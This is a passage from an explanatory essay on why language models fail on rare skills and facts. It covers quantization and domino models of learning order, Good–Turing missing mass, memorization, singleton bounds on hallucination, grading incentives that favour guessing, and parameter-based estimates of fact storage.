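The uncertainty of 0.2 in the slope of the group sizes covers both 18 and 4,200, so the exponent is a poor guide to how much scaling would remove the remaining errors. But in the quantization model, those errors lie on the rarest quanta whatever the exponent is.

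### When a rare skill is worth more

That conclusion assumes that quanta are independent, that each takes the same number of parameters and examples, and that each prediction needs only one quantum. Most importantly, it assumes that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount, b − a, wherever the network uses it. If the amounts differ, the order of learning should depend on how often a quantum is used times how much it lowers the loss.

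Suppose the harbour program gives a 10% chance of cancellation every day, while the true chance is 90% in a gale and 14% on Saturdays. Learning the rule for gales would lower the average loss by 0.001 × 1.76 = 0.0018 nats. Learning the rule for Saturdays would lower it by (1/7) × 0.008 = 0.0011 nats. The program should therefore learn the gale rule first, although Saturdays are 143 times as common as gales.

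Michaud and colleagues consider a case where learning a rarer quantum reduces the loss more per use. The loss before learning is −ln pₖ, which a model would incur if it knew only how often each token occurs, and the loss after learning is zero. The excess loss still falls approximately as a power law, with an extra logarithmic term. Learning a quantum needed for one prediction in a million would then save 13.8 nats per use, compared with 4.6 nats for a quantum needed for one in a hundred. The rarer quantum saves three times as much per use but is needed 10,000 times less often, so it is still learned much later. Differences in loss reduction can reorder skills of similar frequency, as in the harbour, but they rarely make up for a frequency gap of many powers of ten.

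### The domino model

The quantization model also predicts how long rare skills take to learn. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as long. But when Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two parity tasks, one a tenth as frequent as the other, the network took only about twice as long to learn the rarer task. It began to improve rapidly on that task only when it had learned the common one.

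One explanation for this order is the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss responds to that weight. A rare task contributes a small gradient, so the network learns it slowly. Sign gradient descent moves every weight by the same fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Until the network has learned the common task, that task's larger gradient determines almost every sign. After that, its gradient nearly vanishes and the rare task determines the signs, with steps just as large. Adam, a widely used optimizer, behaves somewhere between the two.

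The *domino model* is an idealised model in which the network learns skills strictly one after another and each takes the same time, so the time to reach skill n is proportional to its rank n rather than to 1/pₙ. The domino model predicts that the rarest of the 500 parity subtasks takes 500 times as long to learn as the most common, while the inverse-frequency rule predicts about 6,000 times as long. The exponent of −0.81 that Michaud and colleagues measured implies about 1,150 times as long. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several settings of Adam, and the best settings also gave results between the two predictions.

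With such optimizers, rarity delays learning less than frequency alone would suggest. But models still learn frequent skills before rare ones, and any skills left unlearned when training ends or capacity runs out are the rarest.

Liu and colleagues also simulated networks with more skills than weights, in which skills have to share directions of change. Some skills ended up worse than random guessing because changes that improved the dominant skills harmed them. This is a worse outcome than in the quantization model, where an unlearned skill stays at its starting level.

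### Jumps that the average hides

Several later studies have looked for sudden learning that a smooth loss curve hides. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by example and by direction of change in the weights. They trained a small network to add three-digit numbers and grouped output digits whose loss changed in similar ways. Grouping by ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a one. Only 51% of the digits in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% when they grouped digits by the loss along particular directions.

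After 1,000 training steps, when the mean loss had levelled off, 35.5% of the groups from the finer method still showed a jump, compared with none of the groups from ordinary loss curves. Similar jumps appeared for grammatical patterns in a model trained on English Wikipedia. However, these models had only three layers. A jump along one direction can also occur without a jump in the network's accuracy on any example, since the examples' ordinary loss curves often stayed smooth.

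A network can also make progress on a skill while its loss on that skill stays flat, so a flat loss on a rare skill does not show how close the network is to learning it. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained networks on ten tasks, such as binary addition and finding shortest paths. For six of them, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range of training budgets and then fell rapidly. During the slow stretch, the networks had already formed useful intermediate results, including the carry bit in addition. Deleting the carry from the internal state of a network for 16-bit addition raised its loss from less than a billionth to 0.03.

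### Prerequisites and shared skills

A rare input does not always need a rare skill, since a network that has learned to add can handle sums that hardly ever appear in text. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for leaving out how skills build on one another. It cites a theory by Arora and Goyal in which lower loss implies that individual skills and combinations of them improve at the same time.

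Prerequisites can also change the order of learning. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally common tasks: the parity of one pair of bits, the parity of another pair, and the parity of all four bits. The network learned the four-bit task right after the two pair tasks. When they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, learning took much longer. In a simulated chain where each skill depended on the one before, the most common skill was learned last because it was at the end.

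Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine frequency and prerequisites in one rule. The time to learn a skill, or quantum, is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need it and κ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. Learning a prerequisite lowers κ, so the network can learn a rare skill before a more common but more difficult one.

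In a test with 64 parity tasks of similar difficulty, networks tended to learn the more common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The fall in average loss was 22.6 times more drawn out than the fall in loss on a typical task. Minniti and colleagues then used tasks in which each "child" task built on a "parent" task. When children were 1.1 times as common as parents in the data, networks learned the parents first. When children were five times as common, networks learned most of them before their parents, apparently by a direct route that did not reuse the parent. Minniti and colleagues haven't yet tested the framework on natural language or large models.

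### Common positions that matter little

Frequency can be a poor guide to importance. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) studied this in AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. They found that the frequencies of board positions in its games followed Zipf's law.

In Connect Four, AlphaZero's error in predicting the result rose steadily from the most common positions to the rarest. Common positions tend to occur early in the game, when many continuations remain, and a conventional solver needed far more time to solve them. AlphaZero was more accurate on these harder positions because they were more common. The error rose smoothly rather than in a sudden step, probably because positions are not independent skills.

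In Oware and Checkers, agents above a certain size played worse as they got larger. Players in these games remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These late positions are unusually common, but they matter little for winning because a simple search can find the best move. Larger agents were better at forecasting them but worse at forecasting opening positions, where good play is crucial. For the largest Oware agent, the average loss fell during training, while the loss on early positions fell at first and later rose.

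The openings that suffered were among the most common positions, so this was not a failure on rare inputs. It shows that an average can improve through many unimportant cases while performance on important ones gets worse. The quantization model does not predict this, because in that model a larger network keeps everything a smaller one has learned. Neumann and Gros suspect that the cause is specific to self-play, where the value of an opening changes as the agent's play changes, while the result of a nearly finished game is already settled. They have not confirmed this, and removing all late positions from training did not solve the problem. Their comparison of early and late positions also left out positions that occurred only once, which make up most of those in training.

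### Changing what counts as common

The order of learning depends on frequencies in the training data, which developers can change. Neumann and Gros cite a study by Ruoss and colleagues that compared two ways of sampling positions from human games to train chess networks. Networks trained on every position equally often did better on chess puzzles than networks trained on positions in proportion to how often people played them.

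For ordinary text, nobody has a list of skills and their frequencies. Liu and colleagues used the loss on each token as a stand-in for rarity, since a network tends to have higher losses on skills it hasn't learned yet. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, with extra weight on high-loss tokens. Adding the weight for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps gave the largest improvement, but continuing for longer reduced the gain or even slowed training. They suggest that many high-loss tokens are noise, which one cannot tell apart from rare but learnable skills by loss alone.

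Performance on rare cases can also be improved without more examples. Minniti and colleagues trained a network to turn numerals into English number names from only 300 examples. It did badly on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, for which the data gave little evidence. They wrote a short program for naming numbers, trained a second network with the program's structure, and used its internal results as an extra training target for a ten-layer network. The ten-layer network got 89.0% of the numbers with zeros in the middle right, compared with 61.7% for a matching network trained without the extra target.

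This works because a short set of rules generates every number name. A minor poet's birthplace does not follow from any rule, so a network has to learn it from text that reveals it, and making the network larger helps only to the extent that it can store and recall what that text contained.

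## Facts that appear once or never in the training data

The training text may not mention a minor poet's birthplace. Even if some setting of the weights gives every poet's birthplace correctly, nothing in the text favours that setting over one that names the wrong town. Bottou and Bousquet call this estimation error, and it causes tail misfit even when the learning problem is realizable. Its size depends on how much the training data leave out, and one can estimate that amount from the data alone.

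### Estimating what the data leave out

The *missing mass* of a sample is the probability that the next item drawn will not already be in the sample. Alan Turing devised an estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

Suppose that a harbour master logs the names of visiting boats, and that after 40 visits the log looks like this:

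| Times a boat appears in the log | Number of such boats | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

Five of the 40 visits were by boats that came only once, so the estimated chance that the next boat will be new to the log is 5/40, or 12.5%. An estimate from the raw frequencies would be zero.

To see why the estimate works, strike one visit from the log at random. The boat on that line is absent from the other 39 visits only if it came once, which is true of 5 lines out of 40. The estimate is therefore the share of visits that would have been a surprise to someone who knew all the others. In symbols, if boat i makes up a share pᵢ of all visits and visits are independent, the expected share of boats seen once in n visits is

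Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), summed over all boats.

This is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 visits, and one more visit hardly changes it.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) cites proofs that, for any distribution, the estimate from n observations is usually within about 1/√n of the true missing mass, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 40 visits that margin is about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. With a million visits it is about 0.1 points. Even a good estimate gives only the total probability of the unseen boats, not their number or names.

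The tail of the frequency distribution determines how fast the missing mass shrinks with more data. If a million items follow Zipf's law exactly, the missing mass is about 15% after a million draws, 2.6% after ten million, and less than one in 100,000 after a hundred million. It nearly vanishes because the list is finite. If the list is endless and frequencies fall as k^−1.4, as in the quantization model with α = 0.4, the missing mass shrinks only as n^−0.29, and halving it takes about 11 times as much data. Facts in text may be closer to the endless list. Kalai and Vempala remark that many public meeting notes and posts contain unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else.

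### Why accurate learners memorize single examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used similar arithmetic to explain why accurate image classifiers fit nearly all their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, covers many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. The frequencies of the subpopulations have a long tail, so any large sample will contain many subpopulations with a single example each. A learner may be unable to label a subpopulation correctly until it has seen an example from it.

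Suppose that one picture in a sample of n shows a certain species of wading bird. If that species appears in about one in n of all pictures, remembering the label will improve accuracy on future pictures by about 1/n. If it is far rarer than that, remembering the label gains almost nothing. A learner can't tell these cases apart from one picture, so it has to memorize both kinds or lose the useful ones. By "memorize," Feldman means that the learner labels an example correctly after training on it, but would probably label it incorrectly if trained on the same data without it.

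In his basic model each subpopulation is a single point. The learner knows roughly what the list of frequencies looks like but not which point has which frequency, and it often cannot infer a point's label from the others. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong),

where error is the share of wrong labels, and τ is the average frequency of a point that the sample contains exactly once.

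His numerical example has 50,000 points whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, a sample of the same size and ten equally common classes. About 17% of the sample consists of points seen once, so about 17% of new cases will be points that the learner has never seen. Even the best learner can only guess the classes of those points and gets nine in ten wrong, which gives it an overall error rate of about 15%. A point seen once has an average frequency of about 0.47/n, where n is the sample size. A learner that does not memorize such points also gets nine in ten of them wrong when they recur. This adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, and raises its error rate to about 22%.

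Privacy-protecting training, which limits how much any single example can influence the model, appears to increase errors of this kind. Feldman cites results by Papernot and colleagues, whose networks reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits with private training and 99.2% without it. On photographed house numbers, they reached 82.7% with private training and 92.8% without it. Private training also adds noise, so lost memorization may not explain the whole gap. Feldman argues that accuracy falls more for less frequent subgroups.

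The argument depends on many subpopulations having frequencies near 1/n. Without them, τ is negligible and not memorizing adds little error. Memorization also matters less where a network can work out the label of a rare example from related ones.

### Facts without a pattern

Memorization does not help with the 17% of cases missing from the sample. A language model asked about one of these cases may produce a *hallucination*, a plausible but false statement.

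Kalai and Vempala calculated how often this should happen under ideal conditions. Their training data are n independent documents, each stating at most one fact and never a falsehood. They consider only arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can settle. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, and after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. The model must also be calibrated, which here means roughly that the statements it generates with a given probability turn up in real text at that rate on average. With high probability,

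hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts that appear exactly once) − miscalibration − two further terms,

and the further terms are small when n is large and falsehoods far outnumber facts.

About one line in eight on new pages of the real boat log would name a boat not seen before, so a calibrated program that writes such pages has to produce unfamiliar names at about that rate. It cannot tell which unfamiliar names belong to real boats, and most possible names belong to none, so nearly all of its new names are made up. The program may still reproduce the five once-seen names perfectly. Their share of the log's lines appears in the bound only because it estimates the missing mass.

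This reasoning does not cover facts that follow rules or facts that are repeated in the training data. A network can learn from other examples that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for hallucinating on arithmetic. The title of a published article usually appears in several places, so when a model invents article titles, the cause must be something else, perhaps limited capacity.

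Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to the reply "I don't know". Most of them work at OpenAI, which builds language models. In their "arbitrary facts" setting, each prompt has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possibilities and independent of the answers to all other prompts. Some training examples give the answer and others say "I don't know". The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an informative answer, divided by the number of training examples, N. For any learning algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

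error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm with δ = 0 whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(M + 1) + 13/√N, where M is the largest number of wrong answers.

Birthdays have 364 wrong answers each. If 20% of the training examples are singletons, the two formulas give these limits for a calibrated model:

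| Training examples | Error rate is at least | Error rate that the algorithm guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

For a very large training set, the singleton rate is almost exactly the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can guarantee on such facts.

The proof treats generation as a harder version of classification. The classifier is tested on a set of statements, half valid and half random errors, and it labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. If 20% of valid statements concern birthdays that never appear in the training data, and the classifier rejects all of those, it misclassifies 10% of the test set, so the model's rate of false statements is at least about 20%.

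The same inequality covers errors that come from the model class. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so after "completely out of" it cannot use the "She" or "He" that began the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". It gets at least half of such sentences wrong however much text it is trained on. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls these errors approximation error from a misspecified class, and the birthday errors estimation error.

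### Saying "I don't know"

A model can avoid every false statement by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". The system doesn't violate the bound, because it is badly calibrated to ordinary text and its δ is large. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text.

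Training on log loss discourages abstaining. Suppose that people who mention a birthday in print always give the date. A model that has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days has a loss of 5.9 nats when the date appears. If it puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly, its loss is 10.5 nats. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that δ is the rate at which the loss would change if one scaled the probabilities of all the answers the model considers likely up or down. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training tends to push δ toward zero. A model with a low average loss on text full of confident statements will therefore make confident statements about as often as they occur in that text.

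Developers train base models further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and Vempala note that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before this training and less so afterwards, as their theory would suggest.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this stage because of how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Suppose a test asks for 10,000 birthdays and a model has learned 8,000 of them. If it guessed the rest, it would gain five or six points and make nearly 2,000 false statements.

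They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. The deduction is three points at t = 0.75 and one point at t = 0.5, where a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of about −0.99.

In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested this idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. The researchers then added a simple safeguard to four larger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5): the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary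 grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy score, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard improved the score for every model at every penalty. With no penalty, the model used its second answer to pick the better of the two.

Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of three and nine points. A negative score at three points means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, so the models were overconfident even though the questions included the penalty. Kalai and colleagues did not tune the models or equalise their running costs, and the results do not distinguish facts that the training data lacked from facts that a model failed to recall.

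It is harder to show that grading is the main reason hallucinations persist. The arithmetic proves that a developer who optimises for accuracy has a reason to prefer guessing, but it does not show how much of the guessing in current models comes from that preference.

### Tests of the theory and objections to it

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the share of facts that appear once. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often records were repeated to move the share of facts that appear once from 0% to 100%. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The rate can stay below the share of facts that appear once because its lower bound subtracts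 miscalibration from that share, and miscalibration also rose.

However, the bigram experiment does not isolate the effect of missing data. A bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so it can also make approximation errors by attaching the wrong year to a film it has seen. Miao and Kearns found that models with longer memories hallucinated less. They also found a positive relationship in larger language models they trained further on short biographies, but its strength varied so much between models and datasets that they treat the theory only as a guide to direction.

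Miao and Kearns found that giving extra weight to as little as 5% of the training examples, in effect repeating them, cut hallucination by up to 40%, with a significant reduction in six of eight configurations. Without adding any facts, the extra weight makes the model deliberately miscalibrated, so that it concentrates on statements it has learned well. Miao and Kearns question whether developers should always remove duplicates from training text, as they usually do.

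Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, any innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated.

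Das and Srivastava also give bounds that do not weaken as the training set grows. Without the assumption about equal expected frequencies, Kalai and Vempala's bound does weaken. In a world with a billion facts and 10¹⁵ unseen statements, after about a million documents it would no longer rule out the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Under the new bounds, more data can reduce how often a calibrated model has to say something new, but most of the new statements it does make are still false.

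That conclusion assumes that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones. Work on "language generation in the limit" drops this assumption. In this setting, an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language one at a time and has to produce new strings that belong to it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that if the possible languages form a countable collection (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. It can eventually produce new strings without error because the possible languages have a structure it can use. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study larger, uncountable collections. For every rate β above zero, they construct a collection on which the lowest long-run error rate an algorithm can achieve is β. These results do not depend on how often each example appears,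 so they do not predict how often a model will invent a birthday.

The singleton bound also assumes that people ask about things in the same proportions as the training data mention them. If people ask about obscure people much more often than the training data mention them, far more of the questions may concern facts that the model never saw. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" do not account for how serious an error is.

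In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu tested models on easily confused scientists and asked additional questions to probe what the models knew. Some hallucinations came from biased inference rather than a lack of knowledge. In Hu's account, an association that is much more frequent in the training text can override the details in the question. So a low singleton rate does not rule out errors, even though a high one implies them.

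### What can remove these errors

The bound holds for any learning algorithm, so a larger network trained on the same text has the same lower limit.

More training text helps if it contains facts that the old text left out. Retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when it receives a question, can supply a missing fact without new training if some document contains it. When the search finds nothing, the model must still guess or abstain, and ordinary grading favours guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100% at any model size, because some questions have no available answer.

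When a model abstains instead of giving a false answer, the user still lacks the fact but knows to look elsewhere. Abstaining loses the fewest correct answers where the model has little chance of being right. Kalai and Vempala show that their bound applies separately to each type of fact, such as article references and social media posts, so a developer could estimate the singleton rate for each type and rely on retrieval or abstention where it is high.

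## Storing and recalling rare facts as models grow

The singleton rate limits how well any learner can do on facts that appear in the training text once or never. For facts that appear a few times or a few hundred times, the size of the network matters as well as the data. A larger network may store more of these facts, or it may only be better at recalling the ones a smaller network also stores. A user who gets the wrong birthplace for a minor poet can't tell whether the model never stored the fact or failed to recall it.

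### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of training documents that could have supplied the answer. They used software to find the names of people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training data of two open model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. For example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence for the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Of 300 documents they read that were counted this way for trivia questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

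The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten training documents mentioned both the name in the question and the name in the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Among questions with fewer than five such documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of the two names did not predict accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, and found that people who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on those questions.

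To test for cause and effect, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents. On those that had few, both models did badly and the deletion made little difference. The experiment is good evidence that relevant documents cause a model to learn common facts, but weaker evidence for rare facts, because the first model already did badly on them.

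According to Kandpal and colleagues, Mallen and colleagues independently found the same pattern in 2022, using the popularity of a person or thing on Wikipedia instead of document counts.

On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that matching people would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM has. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, and the figure varied between models and question sets. They also did not expect more web text to help much, because the five collections they studied had different origins but ranked the trivia questions by number of relevant documents in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

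### How many facts a parameter can hold

Every fact needs some minimum amount of storage. If a museum opened at some point between 1500 and 2025, its founding year is one of roughly 500 possibilities, and singling one out takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. This equals 6.2 nats, the log loss that a model avoids by knowing the year instead of spreading its probability evenly. A better architecture cannot shorten the 9 bits, because the year does not follow from anything else. If a network can store c bits per parameter, then F facts of h bits each need at least

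N = F × h / c parameters.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) takes c from two earlier studies. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured about 2 bits per parameter using invented facts, and Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in models like GPT. At those rates, storing a billion founding years would take between 2.5 and 4.5 billion parameters.

This is only a lower limit, and real networks need far more. By the same arithmetic, a trillion parameters could hold over 200 billion founding years. But those parameters must also hold grammar, reasoning and everything else, and a network usually must see a fact several times to learn it. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database with far fewer than 200 billion facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

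In April 2026 Li, chief scientist at the AI-assistant start-up Pine AI, used the storage argument to estimate the size of models whose makers don't disclose it. His test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. About 40% concern facts from Wikidata, such as founding years, and a quarter concern a particular computer scientist's research. He sorted the questions using six "landmark" models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question goes into the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it, or into the seventh tier if none does.

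Li then tested 93 open-weight models with public sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variance. The slope comes mostly from the test's design. A model that matches the fifth landmark gets four more tiers right than one that matches the first. That is a gain of 57 points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. The design does not explain why models from 19 developers lie close to one line, or why their release dates hardly matter.

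The result about release dates is the more surprising one, because developers have been fitting more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that factual accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. It would have risen by 1.29 points a month if factual knowledge had kept pace with the densing law, an estimate that ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Scores at a fixed size on GPQA Diamond, a reasoning-heavy test, rose by about 2 points a month. The interval for factual accuracy still allows modest progress. At its upper end, the same facts would fit into a little over half as many parameters after a year, compared with less than a tenth under the densing law.

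### What the size estimates can bear

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, re-ran the first version of Li's analysis and found two serious problems. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers shared a name. Li's code also replaced negative tier scores with zero, contrary to his paper, which raised the scores of small models that guess a lot. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, though they don't trust the new figure either. The lack of progress at a fixed size remained in every variation they tried.

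Li replied that he had produced the work with AI agents in about four days, and that it could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The figures above come from his revised version, which drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 defective questions. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters.

The revised test still scores a refusal the same as not knowing the answer. Its size estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is about a quarter of that for Opus 4.5, which Li attributes to the newer model refusing more often. The score therefore depends on which facts a model has stored, which it can recall and which it will state. If newer open models also refuse more often, the flat trend over time could hide a real gain.

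Li's data also show that a famous subject can have obscure facts. For subjects with articles in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For subjects with articles in five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. People often write about a famous bridge but seldom mention the year it opened. Measuring rarity by a subject's popularity, as Mallen and colleagues did, will therefore miss some rare facts.

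### Size and frequency in one formula

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted a single formula to model size and topic frequency in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex index, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each of 8,913 references matched a real work in title, authors, year and other details, and a language model judged relevance. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

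For 16 models that use all their parameters on every word, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality across models and topics, and size alone explains 42%. The two coefficients imply that a topic with a tenth as many works needs about twice as many parameters to reach the same quality. The table shows the formula's results for the two extreme topics.

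| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The last row extrapolates beyond the fitted models, but it can be checked against DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses only some of them on each word. The model's measured quality was 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The formula's predictions were about right for the common topic and too high for the rare one.

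Smith and colleagues explain the curve with a theory of how networks store concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and recalling one concept brings in interference from others. Frequent mentions strengthen a concept's signal, and a larger network has less interference. The network can recall a concept when its signal is stronger than the interference. They present the theory as a motivation for the formula. The data fit the formula but don't prove the theory.

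Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median correct reference from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models repeated templates instead of recalling separate references. For example, the smallest Llama gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book with different years.

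The formula suggests that the long tail requires far fewer parameters than the 10¹⁸ extrapolated from BLOOM with a straight line. Smith and colleagues estimate that a quality of 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 20,000 times smaller than 10¹⁸. The shape of the curve may explain much of the difference. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at its start, so a straight line through the formula's values for the rare topic at 8 and 70 billion parameters reaches 0.90 only at about 4 × 10¹⁷. Neither extrapolation is safe, since even 33 trillion parameters is about 80 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

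The study has other limits. The number of works on a topic is only a stand-in for how often training text mentions it, and all the topics and references are in English. Ten references are nearly a third of the literature on a topic with 32 works, so the size of the request may account for some of the effect of rarity. Smith also co-founded the service that checked the references. The other researchers tested it against 301 human ratings and found that it never passed a fabricated reference but failed to confirm 17 real ones.

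### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

A model can also answer incorrectly about a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, trying to separate the facts each model had not stored from those it had stored but could not recall.

Under their definition, a model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the fact in its original context. The model receives the Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words, up to the point where the answer would appear, then either continues the text or answers a question added at the end. It needs to pass only one of these two tests, and passing a test means being right in more than half of eight attempts. A model *knows* a fact if it passes four tests without the passage. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, two questions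 ask where Oasis first played and two ask which band first played there.

The encoding tests never allow *thinking*, text that a model generates to work through a question before answering. The researchers ran the knowledge tests both with and without it.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts, and even with thinking they failed on 11–12%. Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth of pages, with rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking raised these shares by 11.3 and 20.1 points. Out of every 100 popular facts, the model therefore recalled about 84 without thinking and 95 with it,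 compared with about 60 and 79 out of every 100 rare facts.

| Gemini-3-Pro, out of 100 facts | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Encoded and recalled directly | 84 | 60 |
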